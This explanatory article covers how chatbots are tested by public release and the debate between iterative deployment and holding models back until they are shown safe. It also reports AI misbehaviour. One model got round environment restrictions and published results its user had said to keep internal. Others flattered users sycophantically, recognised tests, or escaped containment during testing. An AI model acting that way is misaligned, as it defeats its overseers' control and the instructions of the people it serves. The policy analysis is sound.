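# Testing chatbots by releasing them: public feedback and readiness for release

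## How a chatbot comes to be tested by its users

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Companies test their chatbots before release, but they often release them before finding all the faults and learn about the rest from how the public uses them. Public release means letting anyone who signs up use the chatbot, rather than only staff, contractors or selected partners. The best-known case is ChatGPT, which the San Francisco company OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022, free of charge, as a "research preview".

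In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) said it was releasing the system to get users' feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. It called the launch a step in its "iterative deployment", its term for releasing successive models to the public and using what it learns to make the next one safer.

OpenAI already knew of several faults and listed them. ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible answers that were wrong or made no sense. The company warned that this would be hard to fix, because part of the training had no source of truth to check answers against, and a model trained to be more cautious declined questions it could answer correctly. ChatGPT could also fail to answer a question and then get it right after a slight rewording. It was wordy, usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking, and sometimes followed harmful instructions or showed bias.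 OpenAI had added a filter for unsafe content, but expected it to miss some unsafe text and block some harmless text.

Users could report bad answers and mistakes by the filter through the chat page. The company was most interested in harmful answers that might come up in ordinary use, without anyone trying to provoke them, and in risks it had not thought of. It also ran a contest for the best feedback, with prizes of up to $500 in credits for its paid services. On launch day, VentureBeat (2022) noted that a user had already flagged a harmful reply to a request for a nonfiction-style story about the health benefits of eating crushed glass.

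Some OpenAI staff bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to a magazine account quoted by Willison (2023). A million people tried it within five days. Many employees who had not worked on the launch, including some in safety roles, did not know about it. Engineers set up the servers for 100,000 simultaneous users, which they thought over-optimistic, but the servers began to crash as people in one country after another woke up (The Irish Times, 2025). Earlier trials had given little sign of this demand. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reported that a group of outside testers had been lukewarm about the chatbot because they did not know what to talk to it about.

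Some estimates put the number of users at 100 million by January, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023). That is a thousand times the highest bet for the first week. A company that tests by public release has little control over the size of its test unless it caps the number of users.

### From language model to chatbot

A chatbot like ChatGPT begins as a large language model, a network of billions of adjustable numbers that engineers fit to a huge amount of human writing. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* compared the training to a repeated word-guessing game. The network receives text with a word missing and assigns a probability to each word that might fill the gap. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers so that the right word would have received a slightly higher probability.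 After enough rounds, the network has detailed statistical information about which words tend to follow which.

At that point the model only continues text. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common in its training material. Developers turn it into a chatbot through further training, called post-training. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had people write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and trained the model to imitate these conversations. It then had the model produce several replies at the same point in a conversation, and people ranked them from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot generated replies, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI repeated this process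 several times.

Nobody writes down in advance what the chatbot will say about chest pain or a quarrel with a landlord. Its answers come from the adjusted numbers, which nobody can read like a rule book, so the only general way to find out how it behaves is to try it. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, had a vocabulary of about 51,200 words and word fragments (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*). A sequence of ten such pieces has 51,200 to the tenth power, or about 10^47, possible versions. Nearly all of those are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to test, and each reply also depends on the whole conversation before it. Testers also cannot assume that similar questions get similar answers, given what OpenAI admitted about rewording.

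Testers can work with samples, as they do in most fields, but a sample can easily miss rare faults. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations. Even if the test conversations resemble real ones perfectly, a set of 3,000 will miss the fault about 97% of the time, while a million real conversations will contain it about ten times. The resemblance is never perfect, because the people who write test questions have to guess what users will want.

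### The checks between a finished model and the public

Before a chatbot is released, somebody has to judge its readiness, meaning whether the model's known and likely faults are acceptable for the people who will be exposed to them. The judgement rests on pre-release evaluations, which are any tests of a model before the public can use it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks in some detail. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an update to its GPT-4o model because of sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

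The easiest check is to score every new version on a fixed set of questions covering mathematics, coding, general conversation and so on. OpenAI uses the scores to estimate how useful the model will be. Its own specialists also spend a good deal of time talking to the model to see whether anything feels wrong. The company calls these sessions "vibe checks" and admits that they involve taste.

Safety tests are launch-blocking, meaning that a model that does not meet the threshold is not released. They mostly check whether a malicious user could get the model to help with something harmful, but also cover high-stakes conversations, such as those about suicide or health. In early 2025, OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (the confident invention of facts) more to track progress than to block releases. For its most capable models, the company also tests for help with cyberattacks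 or biological weapons, and brings in red teams, staff or outside experts who deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major new model.

The company then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users while others keep the old one. It compares the versions using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI lists this step among its checks before deployment, but the participants are ordinary users, so public testing in a sense starts before the launch.

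If the results look good, the company extends the new version to everybody. OpenAI did this over two days with the GPT-4o update and then watched the early signs. If a release goes badly, the company can still roll it back, withdrawing the new version and restoring the previous one. OpenAI's rollback took about 24 hours because the company did not want to break anything else.

In a staged release, developers give access to progressively larger groups, or put out increasingly capable versions, and review the results of each stage before starting the next. Some also replay production traffic, the real conversations people have had with a released model, through an unreleased model to predict how it will behave. This method, called deployment simulation, reduces the need to guess what users will ask, but only for questions similar to those they have already asked. A harder problem is evaluation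 awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Such a model may behave differently in the laboratory and in public, which would make a clean test result less reliable than it seems.

### Three earlier public trials

Companies had tried learning from the public before ChatGPT, with mixed results. In March 2016 Microsoft put Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenager, on Twitter. The company described the project as research on "conversational training" and promised on its website that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, as International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016) reported. Within 24 hours hostile users had got Tay to post racist, sexist and xenophobic abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and said it would bring Tay back only when it could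 better anticipate malicious intent.

Meta released BlenderBot 3 to the public on 5 August 2022. Shuster and colleagues cited Tay as an example of what hostile users can do, and they did not let conversations alter the model directly. Instead, they planned to collect conversations and retrain the model in large batches. They argued that a public release was needed because paid testers are too few and may not care about the same things as people who choose to use the bot. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) described the demonstration as "also part of the research". Users had to be adults in the United States, acknowledge that the bot was for research and entertainment and might make untrue or offensive statements, and agree not to provoke such statements on purpose.

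The bot began making offensive statements almost immediately. *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (Hearing, 2022) reported that the bot gave uncertain answers about whether Joe Biden had won the 2020 election and repeated stereotypes about Jews. Meta kept the demonstration running. Joelle Pineau, its head of fundamental AI research, called the replies painful to see but defended public trials as necessary, noting that users had flagged only 0.11% of 260,000 replies as inappropriate.

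That figure probably understated the problem. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, later analysed about three and a half months of the trial and paid annotators to judge samples of the messages. The annotators found 1.1% of the bot's replies inappropriate, while users had flagged 0.1%, so users seem to have left most of the bad replies unflagged. Their flags were also noisy, since the annotators saw nothing wrong with 46% of the replies that users had marked as inappropriate. About 30% of participants were hostile or abusive, by the researchers' admittedly rough classification.

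Still, the trial served its purpose. Meta collected more than 353,000 conversations that users had agreed to share, along with 155,000 pieces of feedback, and published the data for other researchers. Xu and colleagues used the feedback and the paid annotations to train the model towards good replies and away from bad ones. Evaluators rated 94.4% of the new version's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for the old version. It is hard to tell from these figures how much of the gain came from the public rather than the annotators.

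Galactica, also from Meta, was online for three days. The paper *Galactica* (2022) introduced it as a language model for "automatically organizing science", and Meta advertised its ability to summarise academic literature and solve mathematics problems. Scientists who tried the online demonstration found that it made up papers and attributed them to real researchers. Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible* also reported that searches for "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, likely because of automated filters. Meta withdrew the demonstration on 17 November 2022 and thanked the community for its feedback.

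A year later, in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Pineau insisted that Galactica had been "absolutely a research project". In Pineau's view, the public had expected a product, and Meta took the demonstration down so that nobody would be misled into using it as one. This explanation is only partly convincing, because Meta's own list of uses read like a product description. Every answer also came with small print warning about unreliable output, according to AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science*. ChatGPT appeared two weeks after Galactica with the same tendency to invent facts, and became one of the fastest-growing services ever. That tendency alone therefore does not explain why Galactica's trial ended in three days while ChatGPT's has in effect continued.

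### What "release as a test" can mean

*The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, by Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues at Meta (2023), lists the usual goals of putting a research chatbot online. Developers want to collect conversations and ratings, find safety failures, run better experiments and show off a new model. These goals are compatible but lead to rather different kinds of release, and companies tend to use the same word for all of them.

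BlenderBot 3 is the clearest example of a chatbot released to be tested, since Meta had little reason to run the demonstration except to collect data. Meta made it free to use, told people before they started that they were taking part in research, and published what it learned.

More often a company has a product to sell and would release it anyway, though it may learn a great deal from its customers. OpenAI's A/B tests are an example, and ChatGPT itself began to move toward being a commercial product very early. The launch announcement made it free "during the research preview", which suggested that OpenAI might charge for it later, and by mid-January 2023 the company had opened a waiting list for a paid version. According to documents that Kahn saw, OpenAI forecast $200 million in revenue for that year.

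Calling a release a test can also lower users' expectations. On launch day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called ChatGPT an early demo and "very much a research release", in posts that Willison (2025) collected. That description was accurate but incomplete. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, a summary of press coverage, says Altman wanted both to observe real-world use and to get ahead of competitors. Only the first motive is a reason to call the release research. Such a label usefully prepares users for mistakes, but it doesn't make the chatbot's answers more accurate.

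ChatGPT's launch was probably all of these. OpenAI asked for particular kinds of feedback, as someone running a real test would, but it set no end date and didn't say what findings would lead it to close the preview.

Some of a chatbot's faults appear only when many people use it for their own purposes, which exposes those people to the faults before anyone has found them.

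## The case for releasing early and learning from use

People who defend early release accept this risk to users, but they think the alternatives are worse. OpenAI has made the argument most fully, in a series of statements from 2022 to 2026. It rests on five claims:

- Nobody can foresee in a laboratory how people will use or misuse a model.
- What a company learns from a weak model makes the next, stronger one safer.
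- Society needs time to adapt.
- Keeping a useful tool from people also costs them something.
- A few insiders should not decide who gets access.

It is quite possible to accept some of these and reject others, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### What a laboratory can't predict

The best evidence for the first claim predates ChatGPT. In June 2020 OpenAI began giving developers and researchers access to GPT-3, then its most capable language model, through an application programming interface (API), which let their software send text to the model on OpenAI's servers and get text back. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), written by eight employees, reviews nearly two years of this access.

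OpenAI had worried most about influence operations, meaning organised campaigns to spread misleading political content. It had also prepared for people using Codex, a related model for computer code, to write malicious software. Its rules and its systems for detecting misuse reflected those fears. OpenAI caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, but for a much wider range of purposes, including producing spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had not anticipated some kinds of misuse and had underestimated how common others would be.

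At least one precaution addressed the wrong risk. OpenAI capped the length of text GPT-3 could generate because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. It then ran a pilot study of longer texts and found that such limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules. Staff came to believe that short posts, which can amplify misleading content, might be the greater risk. Laboratory work alone probably could not have settled this, because the answer depended on what customers wanted to do.

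Academic tests were not much help either. Some covered only a narrow problem, such as bias about occupations, and some used multiple-choice questions although the model was meant to generate text. Test questions were often worded differently from what real users typed. OpenAI built its own tests and filters for harmful text, and used the filters to clean the training data for later models.

This is good evidence that real use teaches a company things its staff would miss, but weaker evidence for releasing a chatbot to everyone at once. GPT-3 began as a private trial with a small group of users. OpenAI reviewed what customers planned to do with it, limited how much text they could generate, and dropped the waiting list only after it was more confident of catching misuse. ChatGPT was open to anyone from the day it launched. The count of "hundreds" also leaves out anyone OpenAI failed to notice.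 The staff admitted that their attempts to measure the models' social impact had often raised more questions than answers.

OpenAI has repeated this claim as its models have improved. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) quoted its own statement from the year before that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that it could not predict all the beneficial uses of its technology or all the abuses. In April 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the technology was moving beyond benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. He argued that to develop it further, the company had to see it in the real world and get feedback from people using it at work. His argument is as much about making models more useful as about making them safer. Brockman also said that OpenAI deploys partly to sustain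 its business, which would probably make a company want to release early even if it learned nothing about safety.

### Lessons from weaker models

The second claim depends on how AI progresses. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) contrasted two views of how AI might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any mental task as well as a person.

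OpenAI said it now sees AI progress as continuous, with the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI said it used to see progress as discontinuous, with AI systems solving toy problems until one of them suddenly transformed the world. In that case, experience with the weak systems would teach a company little about the strong one. The company could only rehearse, by treating each weak system with more caution than its abilities seemed to call for.

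The reasoning resembles a proof by induction. If a company has made one model acceptably safe and the next is only slightly different, the old safeguards should mostly work, and any failures should be few and mild. The company fixes those failures and moves on to the model after that. Each step is sound as long as the change from one model to the next is smaller than the margin of safety. A change larger than that margin invalidates the argument, even after many small ones.

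In an interview with Nolan (2025) for *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said he thought iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes in between. He was not convinced that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from each other. The blogger thezvi argued in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that several jumps had already happened, and gave GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, as plausible examples. thezvi still supported iterative deployment for the models of the time, provided a company uses it partly to work out when to stop.

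OpenAI had also hedged, calling insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It accepted that the risks of a future model might outweigh its benefits. In that case, OpenAI might test the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release only the tools the model had produced.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a new model built to work on its own for very long periods. When earlier models ran into a restriction in their working environment, they stopped and returned to the user. The new one often kept trying, and sometimes found a way round. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour, and staff discovered it only after some of them had started using the model. The company paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better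 over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the ones they missed to be of low severity, and then restored limited access.

OpenAI took the episode as support for iterative deployment, and it was partly right, because use revealed a problem that no fixed set of tests had found. But the users were a small, closely monitored group of OpenAI's own employees. The episode also counts against the continuity premise, because the model failed in ways that its predecessors had not. If OpenAI had relied on its experience with those predecessors and released the model, members of the public would have discovered the new behaviour.

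Later that year the company treated its strongest models as exceptions. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model as "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time, which meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards. Given the right tools and access, a model with this rating can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of another advanced model because its researchers had raised concerns, and a day later it released an upgrade of a model already in use, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). Releasing the minor upgrade while holding back the more advanced model is close to what Trager's remark implies.

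### Time to adapt

The third claim answers a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so embedded in the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of Collingridge's examples, an early British royal commission thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. People had built their lives around cars before anyone understood what they would do to cities and the air.

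A regulator who acts early on a new technology is guessing, but one who waits for evidence may be too late to use it. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes show up quickly and take few resources to fix.

Gradual release seems to follow that advice. If a company releases a slightly better model every few months, people learn about its effects while they are still modest, and the company can change course before much depends on the model. Schools, courts and employers get some practice with a weak system before a strong one arrives. OpenAI described the steady improvement of models as an advantage for safety because it let the world experience new abilities in increments.

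A chatbot that runs on its maker's servers is also easier to correct than a car, because the company can change it for every user at once. OpenAI did this when it rolled back its GPT-4o update, and it gave the same reason for first offering GPT-3 through an API. If it had published the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that make it up, anyone could have kept a copy and run it where the company couldn't change it. Control over access later allowed OpenAI and Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using OpenAI's models.

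But the effects that worried Collingridge were mostly social, and a company can't reverse those by restoring an earlier version. As thezvi pointed out, ChatGPT's main effects were to set off a huge increase in AI use and investment, bring OpenAI money and attention, and help turn it into a product company. Withdrawing the chatbot a month later would have undone little of that. Iterative deployment therefore seems a good answer to the dilemma for software faults but a much poorer one for changes in how people and companies behave.

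Giving people time to adapt can also be a reason to delay release. OpenAI itself suggested that if a model posed severe risks, its developer might warn the operators of critical infrastructure or limit access before a wide release. It compared this to how security researchers keep a newly found flaw secret for a while so that others can fix it. Under this approach, a small group adapts before the public gets the model. Whether early public release helps society adapt depends on what people need to prepare. Teachers probably have to see what students do with a chatbot, while power grid engineers would rather repair their systems before the release.

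### The cost of withholding, and who decides

The public cannot benefit from a model until it is released. The benefits lost by waiting are easy to overlook, because people rarely complain about lacking a tool they have never had. From its GPT-3 trial, OpenAI reported massive productivity gains for some people doing copywriting and summarising, and applications that had not been feasible before, such as drawing conclusions from large amounts of written feedback. It also said that it lacked a good understanding of the net effects, since some of the same gains contributed to job losses.

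Altman made the case most bluntly in an interview that POLITICO published on 4 October 2026, saying that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency. Republic World's *Accept Some Bad Things* quoted Altman as rejecting tight control even if it would prevent every major hack, scam and other misuse, because people would do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad. According to Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026), Altman expected some of the bad things to happen "as society figures out the resilience", so this argument also relies on adaptation. The pollster Adam Carlson objected that Altman had not specified what the bad things were.

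That omission matters because whether a model does more good than harm depends on the size of the effects as well as their number. Suppose a model has 1,000 helpful uses for every harmful one. The total is still negative if the average harmful use does more than 1,000 times as much damage as the average helpful use does good. The difference between a better-worded email and an attack on a hospital's computers could easily be that large. Altman's estimate is plausible for everyday faults in a chatbot, but the number of good uses is little help in judging the risk of rare disasters.

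Altman's other argument was about power. Asked how OpenAI differed from its rival Anthropic, Altman described the opposing view as the belief that AI is so dangerous that "a single lab in San Francisco should have it" and dole out the benefits. He said he understood that view but called it a completely unacceptable trade-off. OpenAI had already made the same point that year. In April, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) raised the prospect that a small group could hold power in the future. In June, OpenAI's public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) promised to resist AI's potential to consolidate power "in the hands of the few".

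A company that kept a very capable model to itself would gain a great advantage over everyone else, and outsiders would have to take its word about what the model could do. Public release lets journalists, academics and ordinary users check for themselves. This is a serious objection to keeping a model private indefinitely, but a much weaker one to delaying release by a few months for testing.

It also conflicts with the claim that releases are easy to reverse. Keeping a chatbot's model on its own servers lets OpenAI correct faults, but also lets it decide who may use the model, at what price and under which rules. Publishing the weights would give away much more of that power, but the company could never take the model back. OpenAI says there is room for both kinds of release, but a developer has to choose between them for each model, and OpenAI has kept control of its main chatbots.

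### When faults are serious, hidden or permanent

Learning from use is attractive when faults are small, somebody notices them, and the company can undo them. Writing too much and misreading an ambiguous question are faults of this kind. Annoyed users complain, and the company improves the next version. But the company has to decide whether to release a chatbot before it knows which kinds of fault its model has.

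Problems often appear in a mild form in weaker models first, as the continuity premise suggests. But some abilities do little harm until they pass a threshold, and then a small improvement in the model can cause a large increase in harm. For example, a model that finds nine-tenths of the steps in a cyberattack may be useless to an attacker who can't supply the rest, while a slightly better model completes the attack.

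Noticing faults is also harder than it sounds. Users of Meta's BlenderBot 3 seem to have left most of its inappropriate replies unflagged, even though a reader could at least recognise those as bad. A person who believes a confident false answer has no reason to report it, so a company that learns mainly from complaints will hear least about its chatbot's most convincing mistakes.

OpenAI's long-running model provided a small, harmless example of the limits of reversal. Its user had told it to share some results only inside the company, but the model got round its restrictions and posted them on a public website where people were competing to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but acknowledged that several competitors had already seen the method and went on to use it in their own entries. The company could not take back what they had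 learned, and the same would have been true if the model had posted something dangerous.

thezvi drew a related distinction between open and closed iterative deployment. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can responsibly take more risks, because it has better options if something goes wrong. That seems right, with the proviso that switching off a model does nothing for a person it has already harmed.

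### Brundage's objection and the burden of proof

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, made one of the sharpest criticisms of the company's 2025 statement. He had helped to develop the policy and was the first-named author of OpenAI's 2022 account of GPT-3. He praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2, a 2019 model that it had at first withheld for fear of misuse.

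OpenAI had attributed that caution to its old view of progress as discontinuous. Brundage, who took part in the discussions about releasing GPT-2, disagreed in posts that Nolan quoted. He wrote that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, and that "none of it" rested on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

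OpenAI's earlier statements support Brundage on the facts. A year before, it had described GPT-2 as a "staged release", meant to give people time to assess the models and to evaluate the effects after each stage. It had published the full model after seeing no significant misuse. The version of the 2025 post that thezvi quoted described a level of caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power, but OpenAI's page now has "outsized", which sounds less like an admission of error.

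Brundage thought this history was being used to set up a burden of proof in which concerns count as alarmist and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger justifies holding back: "otherwise, just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

OpenAI's first claim makes the objection even stronger. If a company can't learn how people will misuse a model until it releases the model, then nobody can have overwhelming evidence of misuse beforehand. A rule that requires such evidence would allow nearly every release, including the disastrous ones. The GPT-2 case can't justify the rule either. Nothing bad happened, but that doesn't show the caution was a mistake, because a precaution can be reasonable even if the harm it guards against never occurs.

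OpenAI never stated such a rule. The same post called for action before risks fully materialise, and in 2024 the company had promised not to deploy models above a certain level of risk unless safeguards reduced it. Brundage was describing the post's tone and where it might lead. The halted release of September 2026 suggests that the company's researchers could still block a model's release by raising concerns, at least in that case.

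OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. Altman returned to GPT-2 in the April 2026 principles, though not explicitly as an answer to Brundage. According to The Decoder, he wrote that the worries were overblown in hindsight, but that the episode had led to iterative deployment. Altman thus largely conceded Brundage's historical point by tracing the policy to the cautious release of 2019, but he left open how much evidence of danger a company should need before it holds a model back. Brundage has since founded an institute that campaigns for independent audits of AI companies, and he discussed the idea with Rozenshtein on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law and policy (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). With such audits, the company that profits from a release would no longer be the only one checking whether it is safe.

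## The case for holding a model back until it is shown to be safe

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, went further than Brundage and rejected iterative deployment itself. He had spent three and a half years at the company and, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for assessing and managing severe risks. He explained his resignation in an *Atlantic* essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He argued that a company that learns from its failures has to keep having them, and that AI had become too dangerous for this.

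### Robinson's argument

Robinson accepted that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". But he wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and he thought the failures were growing as systems became more capable. As evidence, he cited several incidents in 2026 in which AI companies' safeguards had failed to contain models during testing. He thought such mistakes were typical of "the speed and flexibility with which people operate" at these companies.

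Regular failures are tolerable if they are small, so the argument also needs the premise that a failure could be catastrophic. Robinson took that premise from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board. Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*, a detailed Hebrew account of Robinson's essay, reports that Christiano had warned that a rapid acceleration in AI's abilities could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. If so, Robinson wrote, "the time for trial and error is over", because there may be no second attempt. He wanted "something much closer to perfection the first time", as quoted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*.

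Suppose every launch carried a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster. The combined risk would be about 11% over twelve launches and nearly 40% over fifty. But if the company learned enough from each launch to halve the risk of the next, the combined risk would stay below 2% however many launches followed. Robinson's objection to iterative deployment can therefore be answered if the lessons from launches reduce the danger faster than new abilities increase it. Robinson believed the opposite was happening, but nobody has measured either rate well.

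Robinson wanted leading AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". Valves periodically stick and operators misread instruments at nuclear plants, but the designers expect this and add backup systems so that one mistake doesn't become a disaster. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reported that Robinson thought AI companies had much less redundancy, even though a major loss of control would do far more harm than a single meltdown. As far as he knew, none of the colleagues he had met at OpenAI had professional experience of keeping aircraft safe, running reactors or preventing financial collapses.

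Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson asking for two changes. He said AI companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and that before they create much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure that models make safe choices "when we aren't looking". He said the industry had not even managed to define a well-aligned model, and that good test scores could mislead because models increasingly recognise tests. The second demand is stricter than holding back a release, since it applies before a company builds the model.

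OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can "safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). The launch it halted in September is some evidence for this, since the model had failed the company's own safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). But withholding one model doesn't answer Robinson's complaint that he and his colleagues were so busy moving from launch to launch that they barely had time to consider large changes to how they worked, let alone make them.

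Others reject the premise that the stakes are so high. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk interviewed Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer, who could not completely rule out AI wiping out humanity but put that risk in the same category as an alien invasion. If Kaplan is right, Robinson's claim that there may be no second attempt is much weaker. Lesser disasters would still be possible, such as the AI-run ransomware attacks on hospitals that Robinson feared, but the industry could survive those and learn from them.

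This dispute is hard to settle by calculation. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk sceptical of AI doom, recalls that before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. They found a satisfactory margin of safety and trusted the result because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a trained model will do, so they can't calculate whether a powerful model is safe. A great deal therefore depends on which side has the burden of proof.

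### Who has to prove it, and when

The demand that companies "prove it's safe first" combines two rules. The first puts the burden of proof on the company, so inconclusive evidence counts against release. The second requires the evidence to exist before anyone is exposed. Lawmakers have often adopted one rule without the other.

American makers of dietary supplements can generally sell their products without approval, and the Food and Drug Administration has to show that a supplement is unsafe before banning it. New drugs need approval before sale, and their makers have to show that they are safe. Chemicals used to fall in between. Under a 1976 US law, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency before making a new chemical. The agency had to find any danger itself, and if it didn't act within 90 days, the company could usually go ahead.

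The burden of proof can also stay with the company when some of the evidence comes later. Since 1992 the FDA has let companies sell some drugs for serious illnesses on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, provided they later confirm that patients benefit. The FDA can withdraw a drug if the confirmation fails.

Brundage's objection was about the burden of proof, so a chatbot company could accept it and still release early if it said in advance what it had to demonstrate during the trial and what result would end the trial. OpenAI announced no such conditions for ChatGPT's research preview. On the other hand, a compulsory test before release achieves little if the company is allowed to treat an unclear result as a pass. Unclear results are common with new models, so the burden of proof probably matters more than when the test happens.

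### Drugs, aircraft and safety cases

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, without testing whether it was toxic. The medicine killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to provide evidence that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in many countries, Congress also required evidence that drugs worked.

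A drug company now starts with laboratory and animal tests. If the FDA doesn't object, the company then gives the drug to people, typically 20 to 100 in the first phase and up to several hundred patients in the second. The third phase often involves 300 to 3,000 patients and usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company applies to sell the drug only after these trials. So even this system exposes people to a drug before the proof is complete, but it limits their number, and researchers watch them closely.

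Drug approval also leaves some side effects to be discovered in public use. When a test finds no failures, a statistical rule of thumb says with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below three divided by the number of trials. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, it could still affect one patient in 1,000, or 1,000 people if a million take the drug. Drug companies and regulators therefore keep collecting reports after approval, and don't take "shown to be safe" to mean that every side effect has been found.

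Aviation regulators require a level of safety that no trial could demonstrate. Their usual target is about one catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems per billion flight hours. By the same rule of thumb, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take one aircraft more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers rely on the design instead. If two systems fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. For software, which doesn't wear out, regulators expect developers to trace each requirement through to the code and the tests.

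Neither method works well for a chatbot. Its developers can't trace its answer about chest pain to a written requirement. They also can't run two copies of the model and multiply their failure rates, because both copies are likely to make the same mistake. Robinson's redundancy is easier to build around a model than inside it, through access limits, separate monitors and automatic shutdown. But a monitor adds much less protection if it fails on the same prompts as the chatbot.

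Approval can also fail when reviewers rely too heavily on earlier versions of a product. US regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 as a modification of a 1960s design, but it had a new function that could push the nose down if a single sensor was faulty. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. OpenAI's continuity argument risks the same mistake, treating a new model as a small change from the old one. The experts Robinson wants to hire would bring useful methods, but aviation developed many of its methods by investigating crashes, which is the kind of learning he wants AI companies to avoid.

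A safety case is perhaps the easiest of these tools to adapt. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to write the argument and so bears the burden of proof, and a reviewer can challenge any step.

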